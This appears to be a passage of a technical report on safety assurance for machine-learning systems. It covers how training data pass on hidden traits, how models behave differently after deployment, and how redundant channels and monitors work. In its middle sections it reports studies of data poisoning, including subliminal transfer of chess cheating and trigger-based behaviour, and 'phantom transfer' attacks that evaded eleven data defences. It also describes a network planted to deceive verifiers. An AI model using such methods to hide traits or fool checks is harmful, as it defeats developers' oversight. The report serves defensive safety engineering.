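|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, dolphins and eagles. Training a student model on thousands of insults to either animal increased its preference for that animal, because a model with the same preference had paraphrased the insults. Gisler and colleagues could not rule out slight differences in meaning between the two sets of paraphrases, but a second check found softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of the sentences.

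Both studies used a teacher and student that began as copies of one model. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why that matters. Suppose both start with the same weights and a little training then moves the teacher's weights by an amount d. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. How far this takes the student in the teacher's direction depends on

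dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompts are about. The argument gives no reason to expect a student with different starting weights to move along d. It covers only one small step and a teacher that acquired its trait through training. The owl-loving teacher got its trait from an instruction alone, so the mathematics suggests a mechanism for that experiment but does not prove it.

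Experiments broadly agree about the limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to features specific to each model and finds that transfer between different models is weaker. The effect can also depend on small details of how the student model is used. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained a student that named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it did so in about 13%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

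The same route can carry harmful traits as well as a fondness for wolves. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that cheated at computer chess wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that did not cheat. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Dubiński and colleagues warn that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

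This matters in practice because the model that writes training data and the model that learns from them may well be versions of the same model. The dependent failure analysis covered only the blind spots in a teacher model's labels, but a teacher can also pass on traits through data in which every answer is correct.

### What inspection can find

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well checking the data protects a developer against an attacker who exploits hidden traits of this kind. The researchers gave ordinary questions and answers a hidden slant in favour of a target, such as the United Kingdom, and filtered out visible references to the target. Models from several families acquired the preference, so the attack does not require the teacher and student to be from the same family.

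None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack, though some were unrealistically strong. One used a language model as a filter and gave it a full account of the attack and its target. Another had a different model rewrite every answer. Audits of the finished model sometimes revealed the attack, but they did worse when the implanted preference appeared only after a password.

Success depended on the share of altered examples, whereas for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, it depended on the number of altered examples. A dataset with 2,000 altered examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A data requirement would therefore have to limit both the number and the share, and nobody has established a safe value for either.

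The altered data contain traces of the preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that in follow-up work, people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for traces across whole datasets. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then listed the 20 words or names closest to that average.

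When the method used a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, its list contained a word related to the true target 97% of the time and a word related to a given wrong target 7% of the time. Without that copy, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method identifies a topic but cannot determine whether the data favour or oppose it. Every example in these datasets came from a slanted teacher, whereas a real attacker might alter only some examples.

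A developer who finds a slant in the data still has to predict its effect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore first tried keyword searches and a language model that read the data, but neither predicted any change. They then averaged the untrained model's internal activity over the dataset and added this average to its activity while it answered test questions. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, show how often it named each target as its favourite.

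| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the last is in the wrong direction. Ordinary data without the slant also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, and the team could not explain why. A safety engineer would need to know in advance which predictions to trust.

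In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Forecasters predicted whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset would make a given misbehaviour clearly more common. The main score is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. As forecasters, leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 after reading 100 examples from the dataset.

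A purpose-built system reached 0.80. It used a language model to search the dataset for harmful patterns, then combined that model's ratings with how often each misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the untrained model was to it. On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but too unreliable to replace tests of the finished model, especially since the study covered only datasets of 1,000 examples and measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the system's signals to remove suspect examples, the models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

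### Leaving knowledge out

Developers have more success keeping a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after training.

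Later work has applied the idea to behaviour as well as knowledge. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that descriptions of AI systems in the pretraining text affect how well aligned the resulting model is. A requirement on data can therefore have a large and lasting effect on the model's behaviour.

This is compatible with the finding that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor. Detailed technical knowledge probably takes a great deal of text to learn, so a filter that misses a little of it can still work. If a filter catches 99% of the textbooks and papers on a difficult subject, the remaining 1% may teach the model very little. But if it catches 99% of 25,000 documents that an attacker planted to teach one simple behaviour, 250 remain, which was enough in the experiments.

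O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The same weights may thus be safe in a product without web access and unsafe in one with it. A requirement to leave a subject out of the training data guarantees little about the running system unless another requirement controls the model's input.

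*Beyond Owls* identifies another possible gap, though a narrow one. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill that no model could have picked up from ordinary text. The student saw only the teacher's responses to unrelated prompts, from which the team had removed digits and task-related words. It still learned part of the skill. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. When it learned from the teacher's text alone, it picked up the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content. Developers who filter a subject out of their data should still check which models produced any synthetic data they add.

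### Different models from the same data

Training can also vary while the data stay the same, which limits what even a perfect dataset can ensure. Suppose that every "No Entry" sign in the aircraft example's training images is a red disc with a white bar, and that the images contain no other red discs. One network might learn to identify the sign by its bar and another by its red colour. Both would classify every test image from the same collection correctly, but the second would also mistake a red fuel cap for a sign.

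D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They trained several kinds of model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. Scores hardly changed on the ordinary tests but varied much more on harder ones, such as testing a model for detecting eye disease on images from a type of camera that was not in its training data.

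Choices about the training method can matter even more than the seed. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned student models on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, the rate was 87% with the smallest possible set.

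Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar differences that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because they could also strengthen the effect with more examples or with penalties that hold the weights close to their starting values. Such penalties are a standard way to keep training from changing a model too much, so a developer might have chosen them for safety. The result means that two companies could meet the same data requirement and get very different models. It is not underspecification in the strict sense, because Feng and colleagues compared the strongest effect they could get from each method and did not match the models on an ordinary test score.

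Emergent misalignment also depends on how the training is done. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 27.7% of a fine-tuned model's answers were broadly misaligned. The researchers repeated the training on the same data while blocking a small part of the network's internal activity that they had linked to the misbehaviour, and the rate fell to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

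Other evidence, however, suggests that training data strongly influence behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the number sequences mattered much more than the seed used in training. In the forecasting study, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the kind of misbehaviour.

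These findings are consistent if training data usually influence the model's behaviour most once developers have fixed the original model and the training method. Earlier runs can then be a fair guide to a dataset's effect. They may be a poor guide if another team uses the same dataset with a different model or method, so a data requirement should name the model and method for which engineers have evidence.

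### What a data requirement can guarantee

A data requirement can guarantee facts about the dataset, such as that it includes pedestrians with umbrellas, that two people checked every label, or that a filter removed a subject. Some of these facts are necessary for safety, but none is enough to ensure it. Inspecting a dataset is therefore a better way to show that it is unfit than that it is fit. An engineer who finds no umbrellas has good reason to reject the dataset, but must still test the detector even if there are plenty.

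Training data need requirements on origin as well as content. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and test that model for unwanted traits. This would be useful even where a reader sees nothing wrong with the data, because the test examines the model that produced them. The approach depends on honest records and would not catch an attacker who posts documents on the public web under a false name.

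No requirement on training data yet limits how often the finished model will misbehave. The amount of bad data needed to cause a measurable fault ranged from 0.00016% of the tokens for a simple backdoor to 75% of the examples for misalignment from insecure code. Engineers therefore cannot convert between a limit on bad data and a failure rate without experiments on the particular kind of fault, model and training method.

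A developer who has removed dangerous material from the training data therefore has little basis for testing the model less strictly. Tests of the model are also imperfect, particularly for behaviours that appear only after a trigger, but they sometimes caught what the data checks had missed. Filtering out knowledge is the most favourable case for the developer, and even then someone has to test the model with its search tool switched on.

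## What inference adds to the learned model's errors

A product can fail even if its model passed every test, because faults can occur when a computer runs the model. A memory chip might corrupt one of the weights, or the software might pass the camera's colours to the network in the wrong order. These execution faults arise after training and make the system compute something other than the model the developers verified. An inherited error, by contrast, is a wrong output that the model would produce even if it ran perfectly, such as failing to detect a pedestrian who is carrying an umbrella.

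Engineers can often distinguish an execution fault from an error inherited from the learned model by replaying the input. If a car misses a stop sign, they can run the stored camera image through the model on the equipment they used for verification. An execution fault will probably disappear there, while an inherited error will recur.

### Why execution can have its own requirement

Hawkins's traffic-sign example relies on this separation. It covers only errors caused by shortcomings of the learned component, and assumes that engineers handle random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform separately, under ISO 26262.

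The separation works because engineers can completely specify the platform's job, which is to calculate the function that the weights define and deliver the result on time. They can check whether a processor does this without knowing what a stop sign looks like. Nobody has an equally complete specification for recognising a sign, because training data cover only some of the possible inputs. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated that only about half of the software verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends still apply without a specification, even if people can read the implementation.

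A carmaker can therefore set an ASIL D requirement for the platform and work towards it with established methods. Error-correcting memory repairs flipped bits, timers detect late answers, and partitions keep other programs out of the network's memory. Range checks limit or flag values inside the network that are far larger than any in normal operation. Lockstep processors run the same instructions on two cores and compare the results. One core runs slightly behind the other, so a disturbance that hits both at once causes different errors, which the comparison can detect (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023, *SafeLS*).

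Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, combined several such measures in a chip design for satellites, where radiation flips bits. Under simulated faults, the chip's redundant mode cut faulty executions by 96% but nearly halved its speed. Tyagi (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, found that the accelerator could reach ASIL D resilience to such errors with 38% more chip area, compared with 100% more for full duplication in lockstep, so full duplication may not be necessary.

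None of this reduces the errors inherited from the learned model. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 5% of frames, and hardware faults corrupt one frame in a million. Reducing hardware faults by 96% lowers the corruption rate to 4 frames in 100 million, but the detector still misses the sign in 5% of frames. Comparing the outputs of two lockstep cores doesn't detect these misses, because both cores produce the same wrong output.

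Engineers can derive the platform's requirement at the level of the safety goal and decompose it between redundant, sufficiently independent parts of the platform. They have to assign the requirement for errors inherited from the model to the data and training, or to another channel that does not depend on the model, because the platform still meets its own specification when it reproduces those errors.

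Lockstep is also weaker against systematic execution faults. InfoQ (2025) reports three infrastructure faults that made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration corrupted outputs, and a compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks. Two servers using the same faulty compiler could have produced the same wrong result, so engineers would need to compare it with a result from a different compiler or type of chip.

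A hardware fault during training can also become an inherited error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults while training language models and found that some left lasting changes in the weights. Any wrong answers caused by those changes would recur even when the model ran on fault-free hardware. They reduced the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever a check detected a harmful update.

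### Quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. It can change many answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose one answer from a fixed list. Quantising the larger model, which has 27 billion weights, to 4 bits raised the number of wrong answers by only six out of 31,275, but it changed about 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another.

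Reward models, which score other models' replies, show the same pattern. In one test by Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit quantisation changed 119 of 2,985 choices between two replies, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The changes occurred mostly where the original model had only a slight preference. If m is the difference between the two scores and σ is the typical size of the disturbance from quantisation, the probability that the choice changes is roughly

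P(change) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a margin of one σ changes about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of three σ about 0.1% of the time. The formula overestimated the overall rate of change in all 30 tests of models that output a score. For one model that gives its verdict in words, however, it predicted 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%, so engineers cannot treat it as a general upper limit.

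Changes that balance out on an ordinary test may not balance out when someone is trying to fool the model. Shewale and colleagues also gave reward models persuasive but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. For models with fewer than 8 billion weights, one quantisation method caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. In a second family of models, another method caused more helpful changes than harmful ones.

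Whether these errors come from training or inference depends on which weights count as the learned model. If the quantised weights do, the errors belong to the model, because a chip can run those weights perfectly and still produce the wrong answers. If the original weights do, the 436 worse answers were introduced after training. The original model's narrow margins also contributed, since the same disturbance would not have changed an answer with a wide margin. The most practical choice is to treat the quantised weights as the learned model and verify them.

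Sometimes part of the drop in performance comes from keeping a setting chosen for the original model. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) reports that quantising and deploying a ship detector reduced its average precision from 86% to 81%. The deployed detector gave most ships lower confidence scores, so it missed more of them than the original did at the same threshold. The paper concludes that choosing a new threshold can largely compensate for the missed ships.

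### When identical weights give different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer has no room to store the added 1, but subtracting first gives 1.

Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in which graphics processors add numbers depends partly on the batch's size, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many of 2,400 decisions changed for this and other reasons. The table refers to vLLM and llama.cpp, which are programs for running models.

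| What changed | 9-billion-weight model | 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted llama.cpp with the same settings | 0 | 0 |
| Restarted vLLM with the same settings | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Program that runs the model | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The 4-bit versions had the most changes after a restart. Blagojevich and Sunderland treat changes from quantisation as a trade-off for saving memory, but changes after a restart as a defect, because nobody had asked for a change.

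Long answers can magnify small numerical differences, since one changed token affects everything that follows. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of language models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the models always choosing the most probable token. With a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared.

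If one batch size gives the right answer and another the wrong one, rerunning the input does not show whether the learned model or inference is at fault. The model's margin between the two answers was small enough for rounding to change the result, and the server's rounding happened to produce the wrong one. Both calculations use the same weights, so "perfect execution" has no single meaning until engineers specify the precision and the order of operations. Any departure from that specification is then an execution fault.

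Fixing the order of additions makes an answer repeatable, but not necessarily correct. It also makes lockstep more useful, because two working processors can disagree if they add in different orders. *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) suggests that two similar networks may not finish at the same time, so engineers have to synchronise them before comparing results.

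### Preprocessing and unfamiliar inputs

Some mismatches between training and use are plain mistakes. *ML-EXray* (2021) reports that supplying an image's colour channels in the wrong order reduced the accuracy of several models by 7% to 19%. The developers knew the right order but the deployed code did not use it, so the fault lies in execution alone.

Assigning the fault is harder when the camera or scanner is also new. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models trained on hospital ultrasound images with images from a low-cost handheld probe. When the software distorted each image to fit the required shape, the average error was 49.45 mm. Preserving the image's proportions and adding borders reduced the error to 16.59 mm, and a more elaborate procedure reduced it to 16.12 mm. Even then, the error was 6.9 times as large as on the hospital's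 equipment, so the mismatch between devices remained.

The paper attributes roughly a third of the total degradation to the distorted proportions. That is about right on a logarithmic scale, since the distortion multiplied the error by about 3 and the remaining causes multiplied it by 6.9. In millimetres, however, correcting the proportions removed about 33 of the 47 mm of extra error, or 70%. Both calculations are defensible, so the share of the error attributed to inference depends on the scale used. Developers could also address the remaining error in either of two ways, by training on images from the handheld probe or by using a probe more like the hospital's.

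Hawkins's car also has a different camera from the one that collected the training images. In the example, this is acceptable because the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. But compression and colour processing can also affect the model's output. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments with mobile devices in which 14% to 17% of images received different classifications on at least some devices. The comparison of the two cameras would be more convincing if it included the model's outputs for the same scenes.

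Inputs outside the operating domain raise a different problem, because nothing in the platform need go wrong. Suppose Hawkins's car, whose model met its target only up to a haze level of 0.5, drives into haze of 0.7 and misses a sign:

- If the operating domain includes such fog, the learned model has failed its requirement, perhaps because of its data.
- If the domain excludes it and the running system was supposed to stop the car, inference has failed.
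- If nobody set a limit for fog, the fault is in the specification.

The image, weights and output are the same each time, so engineers can assign responsibility only if they set the limit in advance. A haze limit lets the running system limit the effect of a weakness inherited from the model, because software can measure haze without recognising the sign. The same method would not work for people under umbrellas unless something other than the model could detect them.

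### Prompts, retrieved text and sampling

With language models, a change in wording or settings can alter behaviour as much as a change in code. In April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Anthropic's programming tool to three changes in the product around the models. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. This was an execution fault, because the software did not do what its programmers intended.

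Another was a new instruction to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models. The software delivered the instruction correctly, and the models' training determined how they responded to it. Anthropic fixed the problem by removing the instruction, but a differently trained model might have followed it without losing quality, so the fault lies in the combination of instruction and model.

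In the third change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, knowing that this would slightly reduce quality. The company reversed the change after users disliked the result. The drop in quality came from an inference setting, but the setting was a design decision, not a malfunction.

Retrieved text can bring in errors from outside all three stages. If a medical assistant accurately repeats the wrong dose from a leaflet it looked up, the immediate fault is in the leaflet. The running system may also have failed if it was supposed to use only approved sources. If a web page contains a hidden instruction and the model obeys it, the developers could have prevented the failure either by training the model to ignore such text or by keeping the page out of its input, so the failure can be attributed to more than one stage.

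A model's failure rate depends on how its outputs are sampled as well as on its weights. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt 1% of the time at one sampling setting. Someone who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of receiving it at least once. Always choosing the most probable token might eliminate the reply or make it appear every time. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of weights and sampling settings that was tested.

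### Verifying the deployed version

Mathematical proofs about a network can also not hold for the deployed product. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for example, that no small change to an image will alter its classification. Szász and colleagues showed that existing verifiers prove such properties for exact arithmetic, which the deployed computer does not use.

They demonstrated the gap by adding a hidden switch to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the network uses the result to turn wrong answers on or off. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another of their networks ran on a graphics processor and scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. Every verifier they tested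 missed at least two of the planted faults.

An ordinary network is unlikely to collapse like this, since the researchers built these networks to deceive. But the experiment shows that a guarantee about the weights alone does not cover every computer that might run them. Szász and colleagues suggest that a proof could hold for a deployed network if the computer always performs operations in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the computer's precision and rounding. Engineers would need a new proof whenever any of these changed.

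Where they rely on tests instead, Hawkins restates a duty to identify differences between the development environment and the target one, and to evaluate how these might affect the safety requirements. The measurements suggest what this should involve:

1. Fix the complete version for release, including the weights, precision, software, hardware, preprocessing, batch settings and, for a language model, the prompts and sampling settings.
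2. Run the verification inputs through that version, from the sensor or user's request to the final output, and choose any thresholds again on separate data.
3. Compare its answers with the verified model's one by one, and examine the changes that could cause harm.
4. Repeat the run after restarts and with different batch sizes, to find out how much the answers vary when nobody has changed anything.

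Anyone who later changes an item in step 1 needs to repeat the tests that the change could affect. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions.

The one-by-one comparison also gives an upper limit on the deployed version's error rate. If the verified model is wrong on a fraction e of inputs and the deployed version gives a different answer on a fraction d, the deployed version is wrong on at most e + d. A stop-sign detector that missed 4% of frames in verification and changes its answer on 0.5% after deployment can miss at most 4.5% of the same frames, which is within the 5% that Hawkins allows. If quantisation changed 4% of its answers, the limit would be 8%, too high to show that the requirement is met, and engineers would have to measure the misses directly. Engineers can measure d without labels, so they can use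 much more footage than they could label by hand.

Even so, this evidence is far from enough to show the low failure rates that integrity levels demand. Blagojevich and Sunderland found no changed answers in 2,400 decisions after restarting llama.cpp, but calculated that the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 0.15%.

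## Redundant models and runtime monitors as separate channels

Engineers can add a separate channel that stops the car when the network is wrong, because running the network correctly cannot remove the errors it has learned. Whether this justifies decomposing the safety requirement depends on how the channels are arranged and how often both fail on the same input.

### Monitors, second networks and voters

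The simplest arrangement pairs a learned channel with a conventional monitor. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes Europe's space standards, calls this a safety cage and gives a lunar lander as an example. A network estimates the lander's distance from the surface, which determines when the engines fire to slow it down. Firing late causes a crash, while firing early mainly wastes fuel. The handbook suggests also estimating the distance with a less precise conventional method, and checking whether the incoming data resemble the training data. If the two estimates differ, software can use that check to decide which to trust.

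This way of choosing can defeat the purpose of the second estimate. If the network overestimates the distance on familiar-looking data, the software will use its estimate and the lander may crash, even though the conventional estimate was right. The conventional estimate could prevent the crash by itself only if the engines fired as soon as either estimate was low enough, and the lander would then need spare fuel for early firings.

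The handbook also suggests that developers penalise the network during training for outputs close to the cage's limits. This may improve the network, but it also changes how much protection the cage adds, because the network will make fewer of the errors the cage can catch, while those it cannot catch may remain. Engineers would then have to measure the cage's catch rate again, since the figure for the old network could be too high.

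Another arrangement uses two learned channels with different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each channel needs its own path to the brakes. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a similar-looking design in which separate networks process each sensor's data and their results merge in one shared internal representation. They compare this to ASIL decomposition, but a fault in the shared part could corrupt the output even if both sensors worked. The implementation also projects the lidar's measurements onto the camera's image, so a calibration error could corrupt the combined data. The design may help a car cope with a failed sensor, but its branches are not complete channels. Kirchner and colleagues report no measurements and leave verifying independence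 to future work.

Systems with several channels often need a voter to combine their outputs. If the requirement is to brake for pedestrians, the voter in a two-channel system must trigger braking when either channel detects one. If it triggers braking only when both channels agree, the channels act as successive steps, because a miss by either is enough to cause a collision.

Letting either channel trigger braking also increases false alarms. If each channel triggers braking without cause on 1% of journeys, the pair may do so on almost 2%. Needless emergency braking can be a hazard, and either channel could cause it alone. The pair can therefore support decomposing the requirement to brake for pedestrians, but not the requirement to avoid braking without cause.

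*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a rule for automated vehicles in which a majority of the independent perception paths must confirm each object in a defined zone before the system combines it with other data. The rule removes phantom objects, but with three paths it could also remove a real pedestrian whom only one path detected. The car would then need another safe response to the disagreement, such as a controlled stop.

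Adding voters does not help if they all depend on one source. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) analyse groups of AI agents that must approve an action before it goes ahead. If three of five reviewers read the same outdated measurements and three approvals are enough, one fault can produce a wrong approval. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot raise the number of separate faults needed for a wrong approval if three approvals are still enough, because the original three can still approve the action by themselves.

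### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Suppose a driverless shuttle bus travels at up to 20 km/h, and its hazard analysis leads to an ASIL D requirement that it stop before hitting a person in its path. One channel uses a camera and a neural network. The other is a monitor with a lidar, its own computer and a fixed rule: brake if any solid object is in the shuttle's path and within its stopping distance. The engineers write two requirements:

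- The camera channel shall stop the shuttle before it hits a person in its path. QM(D)
- The lidar monitor shall stop the shuttle before it hits a person in its path. D(D)

If the system takes half a second to react and the shuttle then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 8 metres to stop. For the split to hold, the monitor must do the following without help from the network:

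- Detect every person at a distance of at least 8 metres, including children, wheelchair users and people who have fallen.
- Work out the shuttle's path from its own measurements, or from shared sensors that meet ASIL D.
- Recognise when fog or dirt prevents it from detecting people, and stop the shuttle.
- Apply the brakes even if the network commands the shuttle to continue.

A small gap in what the monitor detects can invalidate the split. Suppose the rule ignores anything less than 50 cm high, so that the shuttle does not stop for litter. Someone lying on the road may be only 25 cm high, and their safety would then depend entirely on a network developed to QM. The engineers would have to lower the threshold and accept more unnecessary stops, or develop the camera channel to ASIL D for detecting fallen people.

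Many monitors for learned components have a different purpose, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes as detecting anomalies or failures early enough to trigger a response. The paper, which applies such monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, also notes that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong. A monitor that checks only the shuttle network's confidence could therefore let the shuttle hit a person the network had confidently missed. To qualify for the D(D) requirement, the monitor itself has to detect the person.

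This is much easier at low speed. At 60 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking rate, the vehicle would need about 55 metres to stop. On a bend, the nearest solid object straight ahead might be a lamp post or a parked car, so the monitor would have to predict the vehicle's path and perhaps whether a person was about to step into it. A fixed rule would probably brake too often or miss real dangers, and a monitor that learned to make these distinctions would raise the same problems as the network.

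Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, divide the levels the same way between a learned component and a sufficiently independent monitor. The network's developers then have less to prove, but the monitor's developers must still meet every ASIL D requirement.

The engineers could instead assign B(D) to both channels. The monitor would need less rigorous development, but the network's data, training and inference would all have to meet ASIL B. Morikawa and Matsubara doubt that the development of learned components can directly meet the existing functional safety standards. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added methods for such components, but for the shuttle this split would still reduce the work on the monitor, which is simpler, and increase it on the network, which is harder to assure.

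*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a less demanding design that pairs a hard-to-verify AI component, responsible for an ASIL D function, with a monitor at a lower level such as ASIL B and a verified way to reach a safe state. The paper says this aligns with ASIL decomposition, but ISO does not permit splitting ASIL D into QM(D) and B(D). If the monitor is at B, the AI component must also reach at least B, which is difficult for the same reasons that led engineers to add a monitor.

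The ECSS space rules let the learned part's level fall less far than ISO's rules do. ECSS grades software from category A, the most critical, to D. Software in a function whose failure could be catastrophic is normally in category A, but a suitable safeguard can move it to B. If the safeguard is also software, it must be in category A. This resembles QM(D) + D(D), except that the protected software drops by only one category. ECSS also recommends against using one learned component to compensate for another.

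### How often image networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how independent learned channels are. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks in a pair could have the same or different training images, layouts and methods of setting the initial weights. The table compares pairs that were the same in all three respects with pairs that differed in all three. The last column is calculated from the other figures with the formula for joint failure, assuming that both networks had the average error rate.

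| Task | Data, layout and initialisation | Error correlation | Average error rate | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All the same | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | All different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | All the same | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22.3% |
| Photographs | All different | 0.65 | 33.7% | 25.9% |

Separate training data reduced the correlation between the networks' failures, while changing the layout or initialisation made almost no difference. But the networks with separate data were also less accurate. For letters, the reduced correlation only just made up for the lower accuracy, and for photographs the pair failed together more often than before.

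Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty and found that the correlation was highest in the most certain group. Even for networks that differed in all three respects, it was close to 1 in that group, compared with about 0.25 in the least certain. A voter that accepts an output whenever the networks confidently agree would therefore accept many of the errors that matter most, although such errors are probably rare.

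The team also trained two networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from more than 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point. Some diversity is therefore useful, but the strong penalty reduced accuracy too much in this experiment.

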